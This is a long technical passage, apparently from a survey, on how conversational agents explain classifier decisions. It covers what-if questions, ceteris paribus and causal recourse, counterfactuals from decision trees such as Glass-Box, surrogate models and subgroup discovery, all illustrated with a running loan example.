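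An agent that puts a computed result into words can still be wrong, because it may have run the wrong request, the explanation method may describe the classifier poorly, or the wording may distort the result. TalkToModel avoids distorted wording by using prewritten replies. XAgent, X-Agent's successor, instructs the language model Llama 2 to reword such replies without adding or omitting anything. The conversation that Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert show in *XAgent* contains some awkward phrasing but no altered results, although one conversation is not much of a test. A developer can trace all these kinds of error by comparing the question, the request, the result and the reply, whereas an answer from general knowledge involves no request or result to check.

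Users may not notice whether an explanation was computed from the classifier. One operation in INTERROLANG has a language model justify a prediction from the text and the predicted label, without examining how the classifier reached it. Participants rated 62 per cent of these justifications positively for correctness, compared with 56 per cent for feature relevance scores, which Feldhus and colleagues computed from the classifier.

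### Questions outside the set

Every agent eventually receives a question that none of its operations can answer. It can decline, ask the user for something else, or answer a related question that it can handle.

When no reference question reaches a probability of 0.5, X-Agent asks the user to reword the question or ask a different one. It gives the same reply when it recognises the question but has no method for answering it, although rewording won't help then. XAgent instead shows the five reference questions closest to the user's, with more on request. If the user asks about a feature without naming it, XAgent asks which one. A list of alternatives at least shows people what they can ask, but it would not include Ana's question.

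These safeguards work only when the matcher's confidence is low. If it assigned a probability of 0.8 to the wrong reference question, the agent would answer that question without warning. XAgent also has a reference question for the meaning of technical terms, and Llama 2 answers questions of this kind from general knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues accept that some of these answers will be false, because they prefer an inaccurate answer to none.

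Developers sometimes design an agent to answer a related question instead of the one asked. "What is the system's overall logic?" is one of the questions X-Agent has no suitable method for. Slack and colleagues count the same question as supported, and answer it with feature relevance scores and a measure of how features interact. For the lender's tree, such an answer might rank income first, but it would not show that the tree tests for an income of 40 or what it tests next, so a user who took it for the system's logic would miss most of the rules.

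The first version of Explanation Navigator had a similar problem. Its language model chose from a set of explanation tools, and when the explanation on screen did not contain the answer to a question, the agent gave a different explanation without saying why. One participant looking at the relevance scores for a single applicant received a ranking for the model as a whole, and could not understand why the two differed.

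Xuan and colleagues therefore added a check. The later version has a written record for each type of explanation, covering its purpose, how it works and what users cannot conclude from it. The language model identifies what the user wants to know and compares this with the record for the explanation on the screen. If the two don't match, the agent says so, gives the reason and presents an explanation that answers the question. In a later experiment, this made people better at recognising what an explanation could not tell them.

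The check depends on how the language model interprets the question, and its last step requires a suitable explanation. If the agent's counterfactual search cannot accept conditions, the agent has no suitable explanation for Ana's question. It should tell her that it can look for changes that would get her the loan, but cannot keep her income fixed while doing so.

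## What-if questions

To answer a what-if question, an agent reruns the classifier on a copy of the instance with the user's change. If *f* is the classifier and *x* is Ana's application, the agent answers "What if my debt were 5?" by computing *f*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the same application with debt set to 5.

What-if questions are the easiest kind to answer exactly. The agent only has to run the classifier on the altered input and report the result, so the procedure is the same for a tree with five leaves and a neural network with millions of weights. The agent doesn't need a surrogate tree, whose output might differ from the classifier's, or a search, which might miss something.

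Graphical tools let users explore what-if questions before chat agents did. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a program in which users edit an instance and rerun one or more models on it. In one example, a user raises a person's capital gains, and a neural network's prediction changes to match a linear model's, which stays the same.

People seem to get answers to what-if questions easily. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), five people with healthcare backgrounds questioned a heart disease classifier through a chat agent and through a dashboard. All five correctly answered a question about changing one feature with both tools, though the sample is very small.

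The answer can still be wrong if the agent misreads the question. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models for the chat agent, and two of the models sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 when the user had not specified a patient.

### Changes that only work together

Ana tries four changes to her application:

| Change | Income | Debt | Years in the job | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
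| None | 35 | 10 | 3 | Refuse |
| Debt cut to 5 | 35 | 5 | 3 | Refuse |
| 6 years in the job | 35 | 10 | 6 | Refuse |
| Both of these | 35 | 5 | 6 | Approve |
| Income raised to 41 | 41 | 10 | 3 | Approve |

Changing Ana's debt or her time in the job helps her only if both change together. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. After the first two changes, which test each feature separately, Ana might reasonably conclude that neither can help her.

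Therefore, even if several single changes fail, another change may still work. One approval, such as the one at an income of 41, proves that a change works, but a refusal rules out only the exact input the agent tried. If a classifier has eleven features and a user wants to try ten values of each, changing one feature at a time takes 110 reruns. Trying every combination takes 10¹¹ reruns, or more than a day at a million a second, so counterfactual questions need a different method.

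Adding up the separate effects of several changes is unsafe when features interact, but people often assume that they can do it. In Ana's case, changing her debt alone has no effect, and neither does changing her years in the job alone. Adding these effects predicts a refusal, but the tree approves her when both change. Xuan and colleagues showed their nine interviewees curves of how an applicant's credit score varied with each feature, and all nine assumed that they could combine the effects of several changes. The researchers count "What could Alex change to get a score of 50?" among the questions that these curves can answer. The curves can answer it if one change is enough, but they may mislead if Alex needs to change several features that interact.

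An agent can avoid this problem by accepting several changes in one request. Xuan and colleagues' agent has a function for this, and Slack and colleagues asked study participants for a patient's chance of having diabetes if glucose rose by 100 and body mass index by 3. But users may not think to ask about several changes at once. Kuźba and Biecek rarely saw what-if questions about more than one feature.

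More often, people are likely to change one thing and then another. *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 134 papers on interactive what-if tools and found that the tools mostly support single steps, although users need to reason over several. In a conversation, the second step can be ambiguous. Suppose Ana asks about a debt of 5 and then types, "What if I had 6 years in the job?" She gets a refusal if the agent starts again from her real application, and an approval if it keeps the smaller debt. The reply should list every value that differs from her real application.

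### Ceteris paribus profiles

Some what-if questions name a feature but no value. Kuźba and Biecek's Titanic chatbot answers "What if I had been older?" with a ceteris paribus profile, a curve of the model's predictions as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The Latin phrase means "other things being equal". The book chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* defines the profile of feature *j* for an instance *x* as

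*h*ⱼ(*z*) = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁, *z*, *x*ⱼ₊₁, …, *x*ₚ)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₚ are the instance's own values and *z* is the value tried in place of *x*ⱼ. For Ana's debt, this is *f*(35, *z*, 3). The table gives a few points from each of her profiles, along with a second debt profile for the case where she has been in the job for 6 years:

| Feature varied | Held fixed | Values tried | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
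| Debt | Income 35, 3 years | 0, 5, 10, 20 | Refuse at all four |
| Years in the job | Income 35, debt 10 | 0, 3, 6, 12 | Refuse at all four |
| Income | Debt 10, 3 years | 30, 35, 40, 45 | Refuse, refuse, approve, approve |
| Debt | Income 35, 6 years | 0, 5, 10, 20 | Approve, approve, refuse, refuse |

The two debt profiles differ because each depends on the values at which the other features are held fixed, so the flat one does not show that debt never matters. The chapter recommends varying two features together when they interact, although the result is harder to read. When a model has many features, even varying two together shows little of its behavior. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) says that single-feature profiles give a complete picture of a model with one feature but are much less informative for a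 model with many.

Profiles are more detailed when the model gives probabilities. In the chapter's example, a random forest gives Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class on the Titanic, a 24.6 per cent chance of survival. If only his class is changed, his chance is 5.4 per cent in second class, 10.0 per cent in third and 45.4 per cent as deck crew.

For a numerical feature, the chapter's software tries 101 evenly spaced values by default, so it can miss what happens between them, such as a narrow peak. According to the tutorial *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus*, the profiles of random forests often have isolated narrow peaks.

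### What-ifs over a group

The same procedure works for a group, as when the loan officer asks about lowering several applicants' debts. In Slack and colleagues' example, the classifier predicts diabetes for 53.2 per cent of patients older than 30. When TalkToModel adds 10 to each patient's body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), the share rises to 69.9 per cent.

These figures are exact, but the rise of 16.7 percentage points is a net change. If the classifier switched its prediction from diabetes to no diabetes for some patients, it must have made the opposite switch for more than 16.7 per cent of patients. The reply also doesn't show which patients' predictions changed. The user has to choose the group, since finding groups with unusual results is a separate task.

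An agent can also give everyone in a group the same value of a feature, average the predictions, and repeat this for other values. The result is a partial-dependence profile, which *Partial-dependence Profiles* describes as the mean of the individual ceteris paribus profiles. This mean can be misleading about individuals. For example, the lender's three low-income applicants are Ana, Ben (6 years in his job) and Carla (7 years in hers). The tree would approve two of them, Ben and Carla, if all three had a debt of 5 or less, and none if all three had more. A loan officer who saw only these averages might advise Ana to pay off her debt, which would not get her the loan.

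*midr* (2025) addresses this by drawing all the individual curves in one plot, where differences in shape indicate interactions. Ben's and Carla's curves would drop from approval to refusal just above a debt of 5, while Ana's would stay flat.

### The model and the world

A rerun shows what the model would predict after a change, which may differ from what would actually happen. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* gives the example of a model that predicts the survival of lung cancer patients partly from their treatment. Changing the treatment in the input shows how the predicted survival changes, but finding out how actual survival would change requires a causal model. Similarly, the diabetes figures don't mean that gaining weight would give diabetes to another 16.7 per cent of patients.

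The chapter also compares two models of Henry's survival. At higher fares, a logistic regression predicts a slightly better chance of survival, while a random forest predicts a worse one. Each answer accurately describes its own model, but they cannot both be right about how a higher fare would have affected Henry's chance of survival.

This also matters for a loan, even though the model's prediction is the decision the applicant cares about, because a real change in one feature can change others. Ben has an income of 30, a debt of 8 and 6 years in his job. If he asks about a debt of 5, the answer is that he would be approved. But if he pays down the debt by moving to a new job with an income of 38, his years in the job fall to 0 and the lender refuses him.

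A what-if answer can also understate the effect of a change if it holds the other inputs fixed. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and compares the total with a threshold of 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 has a total of 200,000, so the lender refuses. With a salary of 85,000 and the same balance, the total is 210,000, which is still too low. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, the raise also adds 3,000 to the balance, and the total reaches the threshold (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

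Karimi and colleagues propose calculating such side effects with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on others and on unobserved factors. In this example, the equation is balance = 0.3 × salary + *U*, where *U* stands for everything else that affects the balance. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out *U* from the applicant's present figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
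2. Set the salary to 85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance with the same *U*: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The agent then runs the classifier on the new salary and the new balance. This gives a better answer for someone planning a real change, if the equations are right. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once. Someone has to work out the equations from evidence other than the classifier. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that, without the full causal model, nobody can guarantee that a recommended action will change the decision. It also describes a later method that succeeds with high probability and needs only a graph of which features affect which.

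Some users want to know only about the model. *The What-If Tool* gives the example of asking whether a woman would have got a loan if she were male. Changing only her sex is the right way to test whether the classifier uses that feature directly in her case, but it would not reveal an indirect effect through features correlated with sex. Similarly, the Titanic chatbot's model did not use income, but it did use class and fare, which are strongly correlated with income, so a richer passenger might well have got a different prediction.

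### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier usually returns a prediction even for an input that could not exist. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* gives the example of a model of flat prices. If a user varies the floor area and holds the number of rooms fixed, the model is soon pricing a very small flat with many rooms. *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* unintentionally gives another example. It varies the age of Steve, a 76-year-old with cardiovascular disease, down to 0, so the model also gives a prediction for a newborn with the same disease.

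When an input is unlike the training data, the prediction still shows exactly what the model would output, but there is little reason to trust it as a prediction about a person. Developers measure accuracy on cases like those in the training data, and the model may behave quite differently on other cases. Questions about groups can produce these unusual inputs without anyone noticing. For example, adding 10 to every patient's BMI turns a BMI of 45 into 55, and the data may contain few patients with a BMI that high.

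The simplest check is to compare each new value with the range of that feature in the training data. Barbu and colleagues limit their agent's counterfactual search in this way, and an agent could apply the same limit to values that users type. However, this check would miss the flat, because its floor area and number of rooms could each be within the normal range. A stricter check, which Karimi and colleagues mention for counterfactual explanations, requires the whole altered instance to be in a region where the data is relatively dense. If a what-if question fails this check, the agent should probably still answer it, but add that the training data contains few similar cases.

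For questions about groups, another approach is to average only over combinations of feature values that occur together. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* explains why this does not fully solve the problem, using the model (*x*₁ + 1) × *x*₂ and data in which the two features are always equal. Averaging over realistic cases gives the curve *z*(*z* + 1) when *x*₁ = *z*. The model's response to *x*₁ is a straight line when *x*₂ is held fixed, so the curve mixes the effects of both features.

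The agent can also warn the user. Slack and colleagues worry that making models easy to question could give people without technical expertise a false sense of trust. TalkToModel's reply to the diabetes question at least states the change and uses the phrase "the model predicts", which is more accurate than saying that more patients would have diabetes.

Warning people about what an explanation cannot show helps, but many still misread it. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, 158 of the 316 participants saw ceteris paribus curves for credit applicants and were then asked questions, some of which could not be answered from the curves. Participants who had seen only the curves and a short note recognised 16 per cent of those questions as unanswerable, compared with 34 per cent for those who had used a chat agent that explained what the curves could not show, and 61 per cent when the agent also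 gave an explanation that did answer their question. The unanswerable questions were about which features mattered most, how a feature had affected the present score, and whether the curves applied to other applicants, so the experiment did not test whether a warning stops people from treating a what-if answer as a forecast.

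## Counterfactual questions answered from a decision tree

To answer a counterfactual question, an agent has to find the change itself, which for most classifiers means searching through a huge number of possible inputs. A decision tree makes the task much easier, because the path to each leaf is a complete description of the inputs that end there. To find out how Ana could get the loan, an agent can list the leaves marked APPROVE and compare her application with the conditions on each path. The lender's tree has two such leaves:

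| Leaf | Conditions on the path | What Ana would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Income at least 40, debt at most 15 | Income from 35 to 40 |
| B | Income under 40, at least 5 years in the job, debt at most 5 | Years in the job from 3 to 5, and debt from 10 to 5 |

Every approved application falls under A or B, so these are Ana's only routes to approval. She needs one change for A and two for B, and the smallest sufficient change takes her exactly to the threshold. The method also works for larger trees. With eleven features and 200 approving leaves, an agent has at most 2,200 conditions or ranges to check, whereas trying every combination of ten values per feature would take 10¹¹ reruns.

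A leaf also gives more information than a single altered application. An agent that searched for examples might tell Ana that she would get the loan with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 3 years in the job. Leaf A also shows that her debt could be anything up to 15 and that her years in the job would not matter, so she could change employers to reach the higher income.

### Glass-Box

The best-known agent of this kind is a voice assistant called Glass-Box. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach presented it in *Glass-Box* (2018) and wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first system to explain a machine-learning model's predictions through dialogue. Its classifier is a decision tree trained on part of the German credit dataset, which labels people as good or bad credit risks. Visitors to a demonstration play one of ten fictional loan applicants by scanning a code on a printed card. They can then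 edit the applicant's details, for example by saying "I am 27 years old, not 45".

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes the system in more detail. It runs on a Google hobbyist voice kit, and a web page shows a transcript and lets people type. A language-understanding component extracts the request, and a small logical unit turns it into constraints on which features the answer may or must change. In the paper's example, the system tells a refused applicant that the application would have been accepted if they earned more than £1,000 instead of £750. The applicant asks what else would work, "disregarding my income and employment type", and learns that paying back two existing loans would.

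Users can put three kinds of counterfactual question to Glass-Box. On the lender's tree, they would have these answers:

| Request | Restriction on the answer | Answer for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | None, but the shortest answer comes first | An income of 40 |
| Why, despite my income? | Income must not be among the changes | 5 years in the job and a debt of 5 |
| Why, given my debt? | Debt must be among the changes | 5 years in the job and a debt of 5 |

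The second request is Ana's question "How can I get the loan without a higher income?", which TalkToModel and most other agents cannot represent. She can express any of the seven sets of features she might be willing to change by naming the features to leave alone. She can also combine "given" and "despite" in one question, or repeat a question to get longer and longer answers. Glass-Box tells her when it has presented every answer that meets her constraints.

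That last message is valuable because the leaves cover every possible input. Suppose Ana rules out changes to her income and her years in the job, which leaves only her debt. Leaf A requires a higher income and leaf B requires more years, so neither leaf is reachable, which proves that paying off debt alone cannot get her the loan. However, Ana can only restrict which features change, not how far, so she cannot ask for an answer that keeps her debt above 3.

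Glass-Box also answers what-if questions, about either the applicant or a counterfactual explanation it has just given. After hearing that 5 years in the job and a debt of 5 would work, Ana could ask whether a debt of 7 would also work, starting from those figures instead of her real ones, and Glass-Box would tell her that it would not.

Users can also ask, "Is the decision fair?" Sokol and Flach marked certain features, and combinations of features, as protected. If Glass-Box finds a counterfactual explanation that depends on one of them, it reports that the applicant was treated unfairly. Finding no such explanation is weaker evidence that the decision is fair, since the tree may still discriminate indirectly.

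### How Glass-Box ranks the leaves

To decide which answer is shortest, Glass-Box compares the path that the applicant took with the path to each leaf of the other class. It collects every distinct split in the tree and treats each as a yes-or-no feature. The lender's tree has four:

| Path | Income at least 40 | Debt at most 15 | At least 5 years in the job | Debt at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
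| Ana's | No | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Leaf A | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Leaf B | No | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the distance between paths *p* and *q* is

*d*(*p*, *q*) = Σ |*p*ₛ − *q*ₛ|

where the sum covers only the splits *s* that both paths test. A split that appears on one path and not on the other adds 0. Glass-Box sorts its answers by this distance.

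The distance is useful because leaves that are far apart in a tree may differ by only one change. Leaf A is on the other side of the root from Ana's leaf, but she needs only a higher income to reach it. A search limited to neighbouring leaves could miss this answer.

However, this distance can miss a change that the applicant would need to make. In the lender's tree, Ana's path differs from the path to leaf A only on income, and from the path to leaf B only on years in the job, so both distances are 1. To reach leaf B, Ana would also have to pay off half her debt, but the distance does not count this because her own path never tests debt. An agent that relied on the distance alone might therefore tell her that 5 years in the job would get her the loan. Sokol and Flach aim to find the fewest changes to the applicant's own data, so their working system may well check for this. Comparing Ana's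 actual values with every condition on the path to leaf B, as in the first table, avoids the error with almost no extra computation.

Even a correct count of changes is a poor measure of difficulty. Ana may find it easier to wait two years and pay off 5,000 of debt than to earn 5,000 more a year. Several answers may also require the same number of changes. Sokol and Flach suggest ordering these by a penalty for changing each feature, by how accurate the leaf is, or by how many training cases it contains. They prefer to let the user supply the order, since only Ana knows which changes she can manage.

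### Demonstrating Glass-Box

Sokol and Flach demonstrated Glass-Box and collected informal comments from 6 AI researchers at a conference and 11 members of the public at a research festival. Most enjoyed questioning it aloud, though some found the synthetic voice slow and clunky and switched to text. Many were satisfied with the answers and said that the customised explanations gave them what they were looking for when the first explanation had not. The most common worry was that nobody could argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong.

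This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Sokol and Flach approached only people who had already shown interest. In 2018 they planned to compare the conversation with simply showing people the tree, which would have been a better test, but the 2020 article reports only the informal comments. The nearest evidence comes from *Explainable Reasoning for Rule based AI*, in which users in many cases preferred a dialogue to a log of the system's reasoning laid out as a tree. But that tree recorded a chain of deductions and was not a classifier, and people may prefer a format without understanding it better.

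During the demonstrations, entering an applicant's 13 attributes by voice took so long that Sokol and Flach introduced the printed cards. They now recommend an ordinary web form. Each new dataset also requires its own annotations and perhaps a newly trained language component. They concluded that researchers who only want to study explanations should have a hidden person play the part of the language interface.

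People also tended to apply one applicant's explanation to others who seemed similar. Ana might tell a colleague that an income of 40 is enough, but it would not be enough if the colleague had a debt of 20. Sokol and Flach warned users about this beforehand, and suggest that an explanation could state which cases it covers. Here, the explanation could use the leaf's conditions to say that an income of 40 is enough for anyone whose debt is at most 15.

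A harder problem is that each accurate answer reveals at least one threshold in the tree, so someone who asks enough questions could reconstruct a lender's private model or learn how to game it. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions, adding noise to the thresholds, or using vague phrases such as "slightly older". These measures protect the lender but make the explanations less useful to the applicant. Noise can make an answer false, and Ana could not tell from "a slightly higher income" whether 38 is enough.

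Berman, Breitholtz and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining predictions with enthymematic counterfactuals*, partly address the wish to argue. They rework the Glass-Box dialogue so that the user can object to a suggestion without phrasing the objection as a constraint. In their example, an applicant says that a better job would be hard to get, and later that an income of 3,000 euros is out of reach. The agent treats each remark as a limit and looks for an answer that satisfies it, so the user can restrict values as well as whole features.

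The agent proposed by Berman and colleagues would also start with common-sense assumptions, such as that nobody can become younger. When no answer is left, it would openly drop one of these assumptions and tell the applicant that being five years younger would have been enough. The applicant finds this useful because a younger partner might be eligible. The design is only a sketch. It is meant for any classifier and assumes that another method generates the candidate answers. With a decision tree, the agent could also determine when no possible answers remained.

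### A dialogue game for rules

Glass-Box lets users say in advance which features to leave unchanged. Another approach lets them reject an answer and ask for the next one. Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024) describe this approach as a dialogue game, a formal set of rules for what each side may say at each point, in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*. The game works with decision trees and other classifiers made of readable rules.

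The system opens by stating its prediction, for example that a beer is a Blanche. The user can accept or reject this at once, or ask why. After an explanation, the user can request:

- the numerical range behind a word, such as how bitter "high" bitterness is;
- the meaning of a feature;
- the reason why the beer is not of some other style, which the system answers with a counterfactual explanation;
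- another explanation in place of the one just given.

The system must answer or state that it cannot, and the conversation ends when the user accepts or rejects the prediction. The rules do not let users go back to an explanation once they have moved on, and one study participant complained of getting stuck because of this.

The counterfactual explanations come from the paths to the class the user asked about. Stepin and colleagues turn each path into a list of ones and zeros, with one place for each distinct condition in the tree, and count the places where two lists differ. Like Glass-Box's distance, this count compares paths, not the applicant's own values. If "income at least 40" and "income under 40" count as separate conditions, Ana's path differs from leaf A's in four places and from leaf B's in three, so the system would first offer her leaf B's answer, which has two changes.

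It then replaces each numerical range with the closest word from a fixed list. This makes the reply easier to read, but the word may not match the range. Suppose the lender's list defines a debt of up to 8 as "low". If Ana is told that she would get the loan with a low debt and a longer time in the job, she might pay her debt down to 7, which is still too much. She could find out the actual limit by asking for details, but she might not realize that she needs to.

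Stepin and colleagues tested the game online with three decision trees, which classified basketball players by position, beers by style and patients by thyroid condition. They collected 60 dialogues, which averaged 14 moves and about seven minutes. Participants asked for explanations in 57 of them, making 331 requests in all. Most requests concerned the meaning of terms or the reasons for the prediction, but participants also asked 76 times why the prediction was not some other class.

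In 33 of those 76 cases, users asked for an alternative to the first answer. In four of the 33, they also asked for a third answer, for a total of 37 alternatives. Stepin and colleagues conclude that the explanation a system ranks first may be far from the one a user wants. This supports letting people ask again, since no ranking would have satisfied everyone.

The figures may still overstate dissatisfaction. The participants were exploring an unfamiliar system with nothing at stake, so they probably made some requests out of curiosity. One participant said the difference between a counterfactual and an alternative explanation was unclear, and that the alternative contained nothing new. The participants were also unusually well educated, as 45 of the 52 who gave personal details had a master's degree or a doctorate.

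Asking for another answer is also a slow way to express a preference. Participants could not say which part of an answer they disliked, so the next one might have the same fault. Stepin and colleagues suggest that the system could ask the user a question when two explanations rank equally. For Ana, one question about whether she could raise her income would settle which leaf to describe.

### When the tree is only a surrogate

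In Glass-Box the tree is the classifier, so an answer that correctly describes the tree also describes the decision. If a lender uses a neural network, an agent can query a surrogate tree instead. The thesis *Argumentative Conversational Agents for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* recommends rule-based models both as surrogates and on their own. To explain one prediction, a developer can generate artificial cases close to the instance, label them with the network's predictions and train a small tree on them. Sokol and Flach planned to build their next agent this way, so that users could customise explanations of any classifier, including text and image classifiers.

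Counterfactual answers from a decision tree are not guaranteed to be correct when the tree is a surrogate for another model, such as a neural network. Suppose the network approves people with less than 5 years in the job only if their income is at least 43, but the surrogate puts this threshold at 40. Both models refuse Ana, and the surrogate's fidelity could be as high as 98 per cent. But the answer that Ana would be approved with an income of 40 is wrong, because the network would still refuse her.

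Counterfactual answers are particularly vulnerable to this kind of error because the smallest change takes an applicant exactly to the surrogate's threshold, where even a slight misplacement matters. A local surrogate also approximates the network only near the original instance, and the counterfactual may lie some distance away. High overall fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a particular piece of advice will work.

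Before it replies, an agent can check that a suggested change would lead to approval by running the real classifier on the altered application, as it would for a what-if question. If the network refuses Ana at 40, the agent can try a higher income or the other leaf. A negative answer is harder to check. When no leaf of the surrogate meets Ana's constraints, the network may still approve some combination that the surrogate gets wrong, and finding it requires searching the network itself.

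A surrogate also makes errors harder to trace, because a fault could be in either the surrogate or the classifier. If two of Glass-Box's explanations contradict each other, Sokol and Flach take this as a sign of a fault in the classifier, which its developers should fix. They mention Cynthia Rudin's argument that lenders and courts should avoid the problem by using readable models in the first place. That would be the safest arrangement for an applicant who wants to know what to change, as long as the readable model makes decisions of similar quality.

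### Large trees and general statements

A decision tree that a computer can process easily may still be too large to cover in a conversation. The thyroid tree in Stepin and colleagues' study used only five features but had 457 paths, 220 of which led to the class "no hypothyroid". After the first answer, a user could have asked for 219 alternatives, one at a time, but nobody went beyond the second in any of the study's three scenarios.

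Many of the answers in such a list may give the same advice. Suppose the lender's tree split leaf A again by years in the job and approved people on both sides. An agent that worked through the leaves would then have two entries suggesting that Ana should earn 40. Excluding features, as Glass-Box allows, shortens the list. Neither agent can combine the remaining leaves into a summary, which one participant in the beer scenario asked for.

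The same limitation means that neither agent can answer questions about all applicants at once. Both approving leaves in the lender's tree require a debt of at most 15, so nobody who owes more can get the loan, whatever their income or time in the job. A loan officer might well want to know this, but every request to Glass-Box and every move in the dialogue game starts from one applicant. The officer could enter an applicant with a debt of 20 and find that every successful change includes a smaller debt, without learning that the same is true of all applicants who owe more than 15. Logic-based tools such as ReasonX can work this out from the conditions on the tree's paths.

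## Subgroup discovery and questions about groups

A loan officer reviewing the classifier might ask, "What kind of applicant do you refuse most often?" The officer hasn't specified an applicant or a group, so the agent has to find the group itself. Some users of Kuźba and Biecek's Titanic chatbot similarly asked who had the best chance of survival.

One way to answer is subgroup discovery, which searches for simply described parts of a dataset where some outcome is unusually frequent or rare. *Subgroup Discovery in Unstructured Data* (Arab, Lu and colleagues, 2022) defines the task by its dataset, candidate descriptions, target and quality measure. A description is one or more conditions joined by "and", such as "income under 40 and debt above 15". The loan officer's target is refusal. The quality measure scores each description, and a search procedure looks for the highest scores.

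### Scoring a group

A common quality measure is weighted relative accuracy:

WRAcc = share of the data covered × (rate inside the group − overall rate)

Suppose the lender runs its tree on 200 applications and the tree refuses 80, an overall rate of 0.4. Of the 200 applicants, 50 have a debt above 15, and the tree refuses all of them. Another condition, income under 40, covers 90 applicants, of whom the tree refuses 60. The two scores are:

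- Debt above 15: 50/200 × (50/50 − 80/200) = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15
- Income under 40: 90/200 × (60/90 − 80/200) = 0.45 × 0.267 = 0.12

The agent would therefore report large debts first, even though more of the refused applicants have low incomes. A group with an average refusal rate scores 0, and one with a lower rate has a negative score.

These scores describe groups and don't explain individual decisions. Ana has a low income, but so does Carla, whom the tree approves.

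Weighted relative accuracy is one setting of a more general formula, which Arab and colleagues write as the share covered, raised to a power α, times the difference in rates. With α = 1 the formula gives weighted relative accuracy, and with α = 0 it ignores size altogether. The choice can change the ranking:

| Group | Applicants | Refused | α = 1 | α = ½ | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 15 | 50 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
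| Income under 40 | 90 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Both conditions | 30 | 30 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

With α = 0, a group containing one refused applicant would also score 0.60, the highest possible score here, but would be useless as a general description. A lender reviewing its policy probably wants large groups, while a lower α suits someone looking for a small group that the classifier treats badly.

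In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that no single score handles this trade-off well. They simulated a small, truly unusual group and a larger, ordinary one, and ranked them by another measure that multiplies deviation by size. Multiplying by size does not make an unreliable estimate more reliable, and with only 30 cases from the small group, the measure ranked the ordinary group higher in more than 20 per cent of trials.

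Yang and colleagues prefer to let the user set a minimum group size and then search for the most unusual group that meets it. This would suit a conversation, since a loan officer can easily ask for "groups of at least 30 people" but is unlikely to have a preferred value for α.

### Searching for groups

The number of possible descriptions grows quickly as conditions combine, so many programs use beam search. The program scores each condition on its own, keeps the best few, adds another condition to each of these, and again keeps the best few. It repeats this until the descriptions reach a maximum number of conditions. Arab and colleagues kept ten descriptions at each step in their experiments.

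A beam search can miss the best group. If it kept only one description at each step, it would choose "debt above 15" over "income under 40" and never test Ana's own rule, "income under 40 and under 5 years in the job". Suppose 55 of the 200 applicants fit that rule. The tree refuses all of them, so the rule would score 55/200 × 0.6 = 0.165, more than any group in the table. An exhaustive search would find this rule but takes too long when there are many features.

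The program also has to choose which thresholds to try. If it divides debt into intervals of 10, it can test "above 10" and "above 20" but not "above 15". Trying every value in the data avoids this but makes the search slower.

### The Leiden system

Few conversational agents offer subgroup discovery, and the most direct example explains a dataset rather than a classifier. *Integrating Subgroup Discovery with Conversational AI for Enhanced Business Intelligence* (Mohamed, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, describes a chat system for business staff without statistical training. The system answers questions about 3,900 customer purchase records.

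The system uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to sort each message into one of four types: a request for figures, a question about a concept, a request to find patterns, or a follow-up about patterns already found. For a question such as "What influences customers to use PayPal?", GPT-4o picks payment by PayPal as the target and chooses the quality measure and the treatment of numerical features. The program pySubDisc then runs the search. GPT-4o writes a business report on the resulting groups that gives their sizes, their rates of PayPal use and some strategic advice.

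The user therefore doesn't need to know what a quality measure is. But none of the four types is a what-if question, and Mohamed shows no what-if answers. The system has no classifier to rerun on altered data.

Mohamed tested the sorting of messages on 100 questions, 25 of each type, and the system got 76 right:

| Type of question | Correct out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Question about a concept | 25 |
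| Request for figures | 24 |
| Search for patterns | 15 |
| Follow-up about patterns | 12 |

The system failed to recognize ten of the 25 pattern questions, which need subgroup discovery. Mohamed attributes this to instructions that made GPT-4o look for causal words such as "influences" or "drives". "What products do high-value customers prefer?" has no such word, so the system put it in another category. The system also often misclassified follow-up questions because it classified each message without the earlier conversation. It classified 12 of them as general questions about concepts, treating users who asked what a particular result meant as if they wanted a definition.

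In a separate test, which Mohamed reasonably calls a sanity check, the reports repeated pySubDisc's figures and conditions correctly in all three cases. The test did not cover the reports' advice, which GPT-4o writes itself without support from any computation.

Questions worded in terms of influence are a further problem. Subgroup discovery can find that PayPal is more common among some customers, but it cannot show that anything about them influences their choice. A report can therefore mislead someone who asked about influence even if all its figures are correct.

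Ten people also rated prepared questions and answers. Their average confidence in using the system for business decisions was 3.6 out of 5, and seven of them chose follow-ups as the least effective type. The sample was small and the participants did not ask their own questions, so the study provides little evidence about how the system would work in practice.

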